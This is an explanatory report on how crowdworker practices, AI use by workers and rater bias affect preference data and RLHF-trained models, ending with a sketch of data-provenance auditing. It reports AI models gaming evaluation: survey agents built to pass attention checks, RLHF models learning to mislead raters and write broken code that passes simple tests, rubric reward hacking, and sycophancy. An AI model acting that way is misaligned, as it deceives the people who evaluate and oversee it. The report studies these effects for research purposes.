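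The classifier rated 21 summaries as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 of those as at least 98% likely. These counts gave the range of 33% to 46%. Keystroke records gave the results some support, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

With so few summaries, the 46% figure had a margin of error from 31% to 61%. The task was also almost ideal for a chatbot, which could do in seconds what took a person several minutes. People may use AI less for work such as drawing boxes around cars.

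### Automated respondents in survey panels

Much of the newer evidence comes from survey panels, which supply people to answer questionnaires for researchers and pollsters. A survey typically takes a few minutes and pays a small fixed sum, while an annotation project can last for weeks and a reviewer may read the work. But platforms such as Prolific and Clickworker supply people for both.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that filled in surveys by itself. It had an invented age, income and home state, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. One question asked humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time.

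Westwood's results were strong evidence that the usual attention checks no longer worked against a well-designed agent, but they didn't show how many such agents were taking real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent on a platform such as Prolific would also need a credible identity and account history, which Westwood had not tested. They also object that he withheld his code. Their point about accounts is a good one, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

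A Prolific-funded study looked for AI agents in real surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The researchers suspected old-fashioned scripted bots because the flagged answers were very poor, while chatbots did better than people on the same survey. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't verify the results because Prolific had not released its detection tool.

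Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* because they also tested their checks on 211 people who took the survey in person. They tried 12 checks and kept the five that AI agents often failed and people rarely did. The most effective detected unnatural typing and pasting. Others used instructions hidden in transparent text or questions that a chatbot can answer more easily than most people can.

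| Where the responses came from | Number of responses | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the survey in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

These rates are much higher than those in the Prolific-funded study, but the two studies used different tests, and the earlier one recruited only people with high approval ratings. Some people who fail the tests may be pasting in answers rather than leaving the whole survey to an agent. Both studies found the worst results on MTurk.

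Ordinary AI agents failed at least one of the five tests every time. An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that passed the four it faced, but the agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1 and took nearly three times as long as a person.

That $6.23 cost is less reassuring for annotation projects than for tasks that pay $1, because an expert may earn hundreds of dollars for a rubric that takes several hours. Someone who sees the same task page for weeks also has time to work out which checks it uses.

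### AI use on annotation projects

The evidence about AI use on annotation projects is weaker. Cox obtained internal documents about contractors who work on OpenAI's models, some of them on projects with more than 10,000 people. The contractors are not allowed to use AI, and two whom Cox interviewed said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor admitted using it for "a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, says its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

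Reviewers on these projects try to catch AI use by looking for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. They aren't allowed to use AI detection tools, because the instructions call these unreliable. They also aren't allowed to tell workers why they suspect them, since that would help cheats avoid detection. This secrecy makes some sense, but an honest worker who writes in a formal style can't easily answer an accusation without knowing the reasons for it. The number of removals doesn't show how common AI use is, because it leaves out everyone the reviewers missed.

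Academic researchers who buy data face similar difficulties. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, usually because of their style or because the worker finished unusually quickly. The 44% figure does not measure the share of workers who use AI.

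More than half of the 44 researchers excluded the suspect answers, but about one in seven kept at least some of them without treating them differently. About 39% rejected submissions, and 30% took no action against the workers. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed also admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Workers who paste in a chatbot's answers may sometimes improve accuracy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from AI models and 165 US crowdworkers with those of trained human coders. The AI models agreed with the coders more often than the crowdworkers did. The researchers had blocked copying and pasting to discourage the crowdworkers from using AI. But a client that wants a chatbot's labels can get them directly for much less money. Pasting is worse still for preference data, because the client is paying to learn what people prefer,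 and even a sensible guess from a chatbot doesn't provide that information.

### Shared accounts and spam

People can also cheat without AI. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, who found people buying and selling MTurk worker accounts on Facebook. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who knew little English and wanted to earn money from surveys, so a test designed to catch software might not catch them.

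*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* summarises The Verge's 2023 interviews with more than two dozen annotators. Workers learned from one another how to hide their location, do tasks with AI and keep several accounts in case a platform suspended one. A worker with several accounts could also defeat majority voting by labelling the same item three times and appearing to be three people who agree.

Some people with borrowed accounts do good work, and the Bangladeshi freelancer who used an American friend's name may have been one of them. But the client may wrongly believe that its data reflects how Americans speak or what they prefer.

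The most detailed account of spam at a vendor concerns "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI project for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, relays an Inc. magazine report based on internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024. The project was supposed to use experts, but the documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many got paid anyway and that nobody verified their degrees. Some contributors whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

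Managers tried blocking or removing contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. In the effort model, this check has a very high rate of wrongful rejection because it excludes careful contributors in those countries. Dishonest contributors can also get round it with a VPN.

Scale said the report was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. The documents are good evidence that a lot of spam entered the project, but they don't show how much reached Google. To settle that, Scale or Google would need to publish an independent check of the delivered data.

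### Which remedies researchers have measured

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested ways to stop crowd workers from using chatbots. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups and asked them to summarise medical abstracts. Without any preventive measures, workers used chatbots for an estimated 27.6% of the summaries. The estimate fell to 15.8% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and also blocked pasting. Combining the direct request with showing the abstract as an image, instead of blocking pasting, worked about as well. A vague request for workers to use their own words had no effect by itself.

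These measures had drawbacks. Workers who received the direct request left out more of the important keywords, even in summaries that the classifier labelled as human-written. Blocking paste also removed a useful sign of AI use. Asking workers afterwards was no substitute, because only 11 of the 31 whose summaries showed the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

The same measures may work less well now. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that AI models can read screenshots, so showing the text as an image is only a small obstacle. They recommend combining several measures and consider live video sessions the most secure. Such sessions are expensive for a $1 survey, but for a rubric that takes several hours to write, a vendor could afford a short call in which the writer explains why they chose the criteria.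 Someone would still need to test how well these calls catch cheats.

None of this helps much when the answer is a single click, because a click has no writing style. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a different way to score workers. The client first gets a chatbot to answer some of the same questions, then groups those questions by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, a worker gains a point for matching another worker's answer to the same question and loses a point for matching that worker's answer to a different question. Workers who copied the chatbot match equally often in both cases, so they score about zero.

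Careful workers score higher because they notice things about a particular question that the chatbot's answer doesn't reveal. If two careful workers are each right 80% of the time and the chatbot is right 70% of the time, as in the voting example, each would average about 0.15 points per question. The method needs enough careful workers to compare, because a careful worker whose colleagues all copied the chatbot would score zero too.

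The researchers tested the method on two sets of subjective labels with five common types of AI model. They simulated the cheats, and their method was the most reliable of those they compared when a group contained different kinds of cheat. It works less well if workers use a very different chatbot from the client's, or if they do the task properly and then change some answers to match a chatbot. It still improves considerably on rewarding agreement alone, which would have given the two copiers in the voting example the best scores.

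## How the conditions of feedback work affect what models learn

Some mistakes in preference data get past every check, and their effect depends largely on whether raters tend to make the same ones. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but if hurried raters all favour longer answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a number, called its reward, and assumes that raters pick the better answer more often when the difference in reward is larger:

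P(A beats B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Here Δ is A's reward minus B's, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Raters pick each answer half the time when the difference is 0, and pick A 88% of the time when it is 2.

A reward model learns to assign rewards from the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model with a penalty of −log σ(Δ) for each comparison, where Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the model gives answer A a reward 2 higher than answer B's, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater picked A and 2.13 when the rater picked B. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the average penalty.

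Now suppose that random mistakes flip a share ε of the labels. The probability that a label favours A becomes:

(1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε

With Δ = 2 and a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the probability that a label favors A falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A reward model fitted to these labels will estimate the difference at about 0.99 instead of 2, but it will still rank A higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. The developer mainly loses efficiency, needing about 2.8 times as many comparisons to measure a slight preference equally well. A developer that knows the flip rate can correct for the flips, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a training formula for this. The correction fails at 50%, when the labels contain no information.

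Hurried raters who always pick the longer answer cause a different problem, because they can make the worse answer win. Suppose A is better but shorter, and a share h of the raters are in a hurry. The careful raters still pick A 88% of the time, so A wins (1 − h) × 0.88 of the comparisons, which is less than half once h passes about 43%.

| Raters | Labels that favour A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
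| All careful | 88% | 2.00 |
| Random mistakes flip 20% of labels | 73% | 0.99 |
| Random mistakes flip 40% of labels | 58% | 0.31 |
| 20% always pick the longer answer | 70% | 0.87 |
| 50% always pick the longer answer | 44% | −0.24 |

Fewer hurried raters are needed to reverse the ranking when two answers are close in quality. If A's score is only 0.5 higher than that of a longer answer, careful raters pick A 62% of the time, and A loses if about 20% of raters choose by length. Collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. When the two answers are equally good, the same 20% give the longer one a lead of about 0.4.

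Consistent bias, unlike random error, can therefore teach a model that a worse answer is better. Further training can then magnify the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/λ), where Δ is the difference in their rewards and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which a bias moves raters' preference for one answer from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. If λ is 0.1, a model that used to give the two answers equally often would then give the favoured one about 77% of the time, or at odds of 3.3 to 1. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it can still turn a small bias among raters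 into a large one in the model.

### How often early raters agreed

The early RLHF projects reported agreement rates, which roughly indicate how noisy their preference data was. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave Scale AI instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but still often disagreed with its workers. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI paid people by the hour to compare summaries, and agreement was better.

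| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | Rate by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, positive-sounding text, 2019 | Workers and researchers | 38% | 25% |
| OpenAI, summaries, 2019 | Workers and researchers | 46% | 25% |
| OpenAI, summaries, 2020 | Workers and researchers | 73% | 50% |
| Anthropic, conversations, 2022 | Workers and researchers | About 63% | 50% |
| InstructGPT, training group, 2022 | Workers and one another | 72.6% | 50% |
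| InstructGPT, second group, 2022 | Workers and one another | 77.3% | 50% |

These numbers are better than they look, because two raters would agree only 79% of the time on a pair with Δ = 2 even if neither made a mistake. In the 2020 project, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and the rate for workers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Taking the most common answer of three workers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

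Anthropic's 63% is the lowest of the two-way rates. Bai and colleagues called it poor, but they had largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and had selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their choices. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of filtering. Workers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warned against reading much into this.

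A high agreement rate wouldn't have ruled out bias. If every rater picked the longer answer, they would agree 100% of the time.

### How working conditions could cause errors

Time limits can cause both random and systematic errors. A tired worker may misread an answer and click the wrong button, which is a roughly random error. But a worker who has no time to check the content may judge an answer by how long or confident it looks, and many others in the same position will do the same. The review *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reports that strict limits on viewing time reduce annotators' performance and that long sessions without breaks make their answers more variable.

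More time doesn't always help, though. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on checking labels suggested by AI, people averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each of the rest, and those who took longer overall were more likely to "correct" labels that were already right. The researchers did not set these times, so the slower people may have taken longer because they were unsure.

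Vague guidelines leave workers to decide what "better" means. If they all decide differently, the result looks like random noise. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when researchers asked one overall question, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they asked about each separately. OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT and stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because they had to speculate too much about how somebody might use it.

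Clear guidelines also reflect the client's choice of which qualities to put first. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness when they made training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. A contractor who followed these instructions correctly could have reversed their preference between the same two answers from one stage to the other.

Raters working outside their expertise tend to make consistent errors, because the mistakes they miss are usually the ones that look plausible. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Testing a link takes a few seconds, while checking a legal citation or a drug dose can take all the time allotted to a task. Having several people rate the same reply won't help if they all lack the same knowledge.

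Guessing what the client wants is a sensible strategy for workers who can lose a project after a bad review. Some clients want this, such as those that pay people to apply their safety policy. But a client that wants to learn what people like instead gets their guesses about what a reviewer likes. For the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers told people to give their own opinion and not to follow an outside standard. That seems an easy precaution, at least if the vendor doesn't then penalise those who disagree with the majority. It is hard to tell how often workers guess, because a click doesn't show whether it was a guess or an honest opinion.

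### Who gets recruited

Recruitment can change what a model learns even if every rater is careful and honest. Suppose 70% of one group prefers answer A and 70% of another prefers B. A wins 62% of the comparisons if 80% of the raters come from the first group, and B wins 62% if 80% come from the second. The reward model is trained only on the choices, so it learns the recruited raters' preferences as if they were everyone's.

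Anthropic mainly used US-based MTurk workers with a special qualification, after spot checks suggested that the site's general and international workers produced poorer data. The company did not study this difference systematically. Its choice may have improved the writing, but it also meant that the assistant learned the preferences of a narrower group of people.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany, recruited through Prolific, to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did.

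The researchers then fine-tuned seven AI models separately on each group's ratings. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. These differences are real but fairly modest. The topic is likely to divide people, and calling one score "better" assumes a standard that some of the participants might reject.

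How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating, even conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's answer. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, so a developer can't represent "conservatives" or "women" by hiring a few of each.

Gig platforms can broaden recruitment as well as narrow it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used a data-labelling platform to hire 3,603 people in five countries, and nobody completed more than 249 conversations. At Anthropic in 2022, about 20 people had produced most of the feedback data. The difference seems to come from what the client asked for rather than the use of a platform.

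### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers usually study bad labels by adding mistakes to an existing dataset. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in Anthropic's public preference data at rates from 0% to 50%, then trained reward models of two sizes on the results. The average difference in reward halved at 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The Bradley–Terry calculation is reasonably close, at about 20% for Δ = 2.

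The damage barely showed in the usual test of a reward model, which measures how accurately it predicts the preferred answer. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it was still above 61%. The models also relied more on length as the labels got worse, so one trained on pure noise still tended to score answers by length.

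Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks. Yet the reward model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, which also contain mistakes, so the experiment measures the effect of adding errors but not how many the original labels contained.

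The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. In Wu's experiment, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. This is worrying because people presumably make most of their honest mistakes on close calls. Many other experiments, including those in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), flip labels evenly across the dataset, which probably makes reward models look more robust to human error than they are. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method that instead lets the chance of a flip depend on the pair.

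Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model trained on graded ratings and found that the model's results hardly changed when the researchers shifted how raters used the scale. Random noise hurt more. The model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50% and 0.532, close to chance, with 100%. Shifting the scale presumably does little harm because a rater who calls everything "much better" can still put the right answer first. A preference for long answers, by contrast, changes which answer comes first.

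Nobody knows how many labels in real datasets are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in Anthropic's dataset at 39%, and in another human-labelled dataset, HelpSteer, at under 4%. *RLTHF* (2025) treats as suspect the 25% of Anthropic's labels that contradicted the predictions of a reward model trained on all of them. Such estimates can't fully separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement, and the gap between 25% and 39% for much the same data shows how rough they are.

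Some of the apparent noise may also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from their analysis of preference datasets. This reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had been answering at random, removing them should have shifted the averages less. The remaining annotators weren't necessarily right, but developers take a risk when they treat inconsistency as harmless noise.

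Wu also tested how well people know their own choices. Fifty Prolific workers compared pairs of answers, and on some trials the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps. This makes the written reasons that vendors collect look like weaker evidence of careful judgement. It doesn't prove that the workers' first choices were careless, since they could no longer see the two answers side by side.

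Software bugs can also corrupt labels after the raters have finished. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. When its maintainers corrected the scores, the preferred answer changed in nearly half the examples.

A rater who deliberately corrupts feedback may do more harm than a careless one who rates just as much, because deliberate errors can all skew the data in the same direction. Limiting how much of a dataset one person supplies reduces this risk and also protects against ordinary bias.

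### Why feedback can reward flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-studied example of a consistent bias. People seem to like it. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

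Those people were users talking about their own concerns, and a paid rater judging a stranger's conversation may care less about flattery. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested reward models directly. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers to those questions, sycophancy rose with the number of answers to choose from, while on the other questions it fell.

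These reward models therefore favoured the truth more often than not, which fits a newer study of the underlying data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often came where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Some human feedback does teach flattery, but the pressure towards agreement varied with the dataset, the subject and the instructions to annotators.

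Task design may be part of the reason. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to reward agreement with it. Anthropic's workers in 2022 did both, while OpenAI's contractors mostly rated answers to customers' prompts. This is a conjecture, but a vendor could easily test it by having workers swap conversations before rating them.

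Developers can also reduce the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires software that reliably recognises agreement, and a model may learn during training to agree in ways the software does not detect.

### Convincing wrong answers

Models can win approval for wrong answers in ways other than flattery. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing in general. In one task, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answers. The researchers hired 35 people on Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program worked.

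After RLHF, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For faulty programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own simple tests.

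The raters made an effort to judge correctly. They earned $3 for a correct judgement about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used their full three minutes on model outputs from before and after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models' errors misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious weaknesses. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to be right, and its training couldn't distinguish a true argument from a merely persuasive one.

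They repaired one of the three settings, used a newer model and repeated the training. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they put the missing-text problems back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so part of the original result may have depended on the older model. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't read everything either. But their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the setup as standard practice.

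Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests or retrain the programming model, so they haven't shown that the effect is absent there. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a well-run project, but a good warning about what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the facts. A gig worker with three minutes and no access to the source document lacks the facts in much the same way as that reward model.

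*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar results. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to over 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased the use of empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

### Can developers rely less on crowd ratings?

These problems may matter less now that developers depend less on quick ratings by crowdworkers. Developers can instead ask an AI model to judge answers, use tasks that a computer can check, or pay experts to write rubrics. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI models, because raters' biases pass into the reward even when training works perfectly.

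AI judges seem to make fewer random mistakes. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 chatbot answers, with about five workers per answer. OpenAI's model o3 agreed with the average human score more closely than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (0.58 versus 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers reviewed disagreements between the AI and the workers, they usually sided with the AI and suspected that the workers had lacked knowledge or time.

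*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result. Two research assistants agreed 72.9% of the time on whether a chatbot had raised a particular point, and an AI model agreed with them 79.0% of the time. If all of their mistakes were independent, each person would have been right about 84% of the time and the AI about 93%. But the AI quite likely shares some of people's biases, since AI judges have usually learned from human feedback. In that case, part of its agreement with the assistants consists of shared mistakes.

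AI judges also have weaknesses. Wu tested 15 models as judges and found that most detected when someone calmly misreported their choice. But when explicitly pressed to change its verdict, the typical model did so 91% of the time. This may not matter much in practice, because several of the models are now old and nobody argues with a judge during ordinary training. Still, it suggests that a judge's first verdict is more reliable than its answer to a challenge.

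Automatic checks avoid raters' biases but depend on the quality of the tests. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues based the model's reward on only the two simplest tests, to imitate what people would check. The model learned to write broken programs that passed these tests. Training on the full set of tests improved correctness, but someone has to write that set, which isn't possible for most professional work.

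### When one criterion scores thousands of answers

Rubrics cover some of this work, but a model can learn to score well on one without giving good answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of this to the usual way of adding up points, which lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for spotting a dangerous drug interaction and 2 points for each of five easier criteria. An answer that misses the interaction but meets the five easier criteria scores 10 out of 15, while one that catches it and meets two of the others scores 9.

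The judge can also be too generous. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", when a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is missing. A stronger judge would catch more of this, but it can't fix the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its earlier version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges assessed overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more than it punished long-windedness, irrelevance and factual errors. This resembles the bias of a hurried rater who likes long answers, but here it came from a rubric that was presumably written with care.

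When there are fewer human judgements, each can carry more weight. In a set of 33,000 rankings, one careless ranking has little influence, and others can offset it. But if a specialist includes the same faulty criterion in 100 rubrics, and training applies each rubric to 40 answers, the same error affects the scoring of 4,000 answers. *RLTHF* raises a related concern that when people label only the cases that are hard for an AI model, wrong labels are more likely to spread through later rounds of training. However, people with fewer items to label may also make fewer mistakes.

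One big advantage of rubrics over ratings is that another expert can read them. An accountant could quickly spot the missing borrowing cost in the rubric for the bakery's oven, whereas a bias spread over thousands of clicks is hard to see. Correcting that criterion once corrects every later score. Paying a second specialist to review each rubric therefore looks like better value than a second opinion on each preference rating.

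Researchers are also working on automatic remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria during training so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers to check whether the model is exploiting its usual judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training, and points out that existing remedies leave the faults in place. Both ideas seem useful, but neither can supply professional knowledge that the rubric's writer lacked.

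### Is gig work the cause?

The experiments give good evidence that wrong labels damage reward models, that biased labels can change a model's behaviour, and that different raters produce somewhat different models. Much less evidence connects these errors to how gig platforms treat workers. Wu swapped labels by computer, so working conditions didn't cause those errors. Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit, so their results can't show whether more time would have helped.

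Comparisons between projects are unreliable. OpenAI paid people by the hour to compare summaries, and they agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Anthropic's workers, mostly from MTurk, which pays by the task, judged open-ended conversations and agreed with researchers 63% of the time. Pay might explain some of the gap, but open-ended conversations are harder to judge than summaries, and Anthropic gave its workers looser instructions.

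Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the most direct argument that working conditions affect what models learn. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Since many raters work for the same vendor under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between preferences within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The value of 0.1 is an assumption, as nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and the researchers state that their idea is a hypothesis.

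The effect is also hard to detect afterward. Liu and colleagues note that a finished model's performance reflects the work of many annotators and appears only after a delay, so it is a poor measure of how carefully any one of them worked. Outsiders usually can't see how long an annotator had worked that day or what else they had been reading.

It is still plausible that poor working conditions lead to worse models. Careful judgement takes time, and many workers in the 2025 US survey said they didn't get enough. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning workers different time limits and forms of pay, having them all rate the same pairs, and training a separate reward model on each group's ratings. Vendors already set the limits and the pay, so the experiment would cost them little more than the ratings.

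## How the origin of the data can be audited

An auditor tracing a preference label would want to know who made it, which instructions and terms the worker accepted, what the job paid, whether the worker used AI, and which models the developer trained on the label. Somebody usually knows each of these things at the time, but the vendor keeps the payment records separately from the developer's training records, and the two companies have little reason to combine them.

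### A specimen record

The fictional record below is for the earlier example, in which a worker preferred a correct but slightly long answer about why the sky is blue.

| Entry | Specimen | Where it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 2 on a scale from 1 (A is much better) to 7 (B is much better) | The developer stores only that A won |
| Answers | A from model version 31, B from version 32 | The vendor and the worker see no version numbers |
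| Client | An AI developer, under the code name "Blue Kettle" | The worker sees only the code name |
| Instructions | Vendor's guidelines, version 4, based on the client's version 2 | The vendor overwrites old versions |
| Worker | W-7Q3, a former teacher in Canada | The delivered file leaves out the worker |
| Terms | Contract of March 3, 2026, which allows chatbot training and bans resale | The contract stays with the vendor |
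| Pay | $1 for four minutes at $15 an hour; the task took six minutes | The payroll leaves out unpaid minutes |
| AI use | Worker declared none; software detected no pasting | The vendor delivers no evidence either way |
| Checks | A second worker chose 5; a reviewer kept the 2 | The developer gets only the final label |
| Use in training | Reward model 12, then chatbot version 33 | Only the developer knows, and it may not keep a list |

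The developer generates both answers and sends them to the vendor with its guidelines. It can hide the model versions from the worker, but it has to keep its own record of them or the comparison will be hard to interpret later.

The vendor rewrites the guidelines and gives the project a code name. If it later edits the guidelines without saving the old version, an auditor could judge a rating made in March against rules written in June.

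Suppose a worker spends six minutes on a task that the platform pays as four minutes of work. The payroll would show $15 an hour, but the worker would have earned $10. An auditor would need the platform's timing data to notice the difference.

The second worker slightly preferred the other answer, but this disagreement is lost when the vendor delivers only the final label. The developer mixes that label with thousands of others, trains a reward model on them, and uses the reward model's scores to train a chatbot. The developer's training files can show that the label was used, but not how much it affected any particular answer. If another company trains a model on the chatbot's output, the label may influence that model too, even if the company has never dealt with the vendor.

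Storing all this would be cheap, since a million records of about a kilobyte each would take up one gigabyte. Getting several companies to fill in the same record and trust each other's entries would be harder. A hash, which is a short code that software calculates from a file, could help with trust because changing a single letter of the file changes the code. If each company signs the hash before passing the record on, an auditor can tell whether anyone altered the record afterwards. This wouldn't catch an entry that was false from the start, such as a declaration from a worker who had secretly asked a chatbot on their phone.

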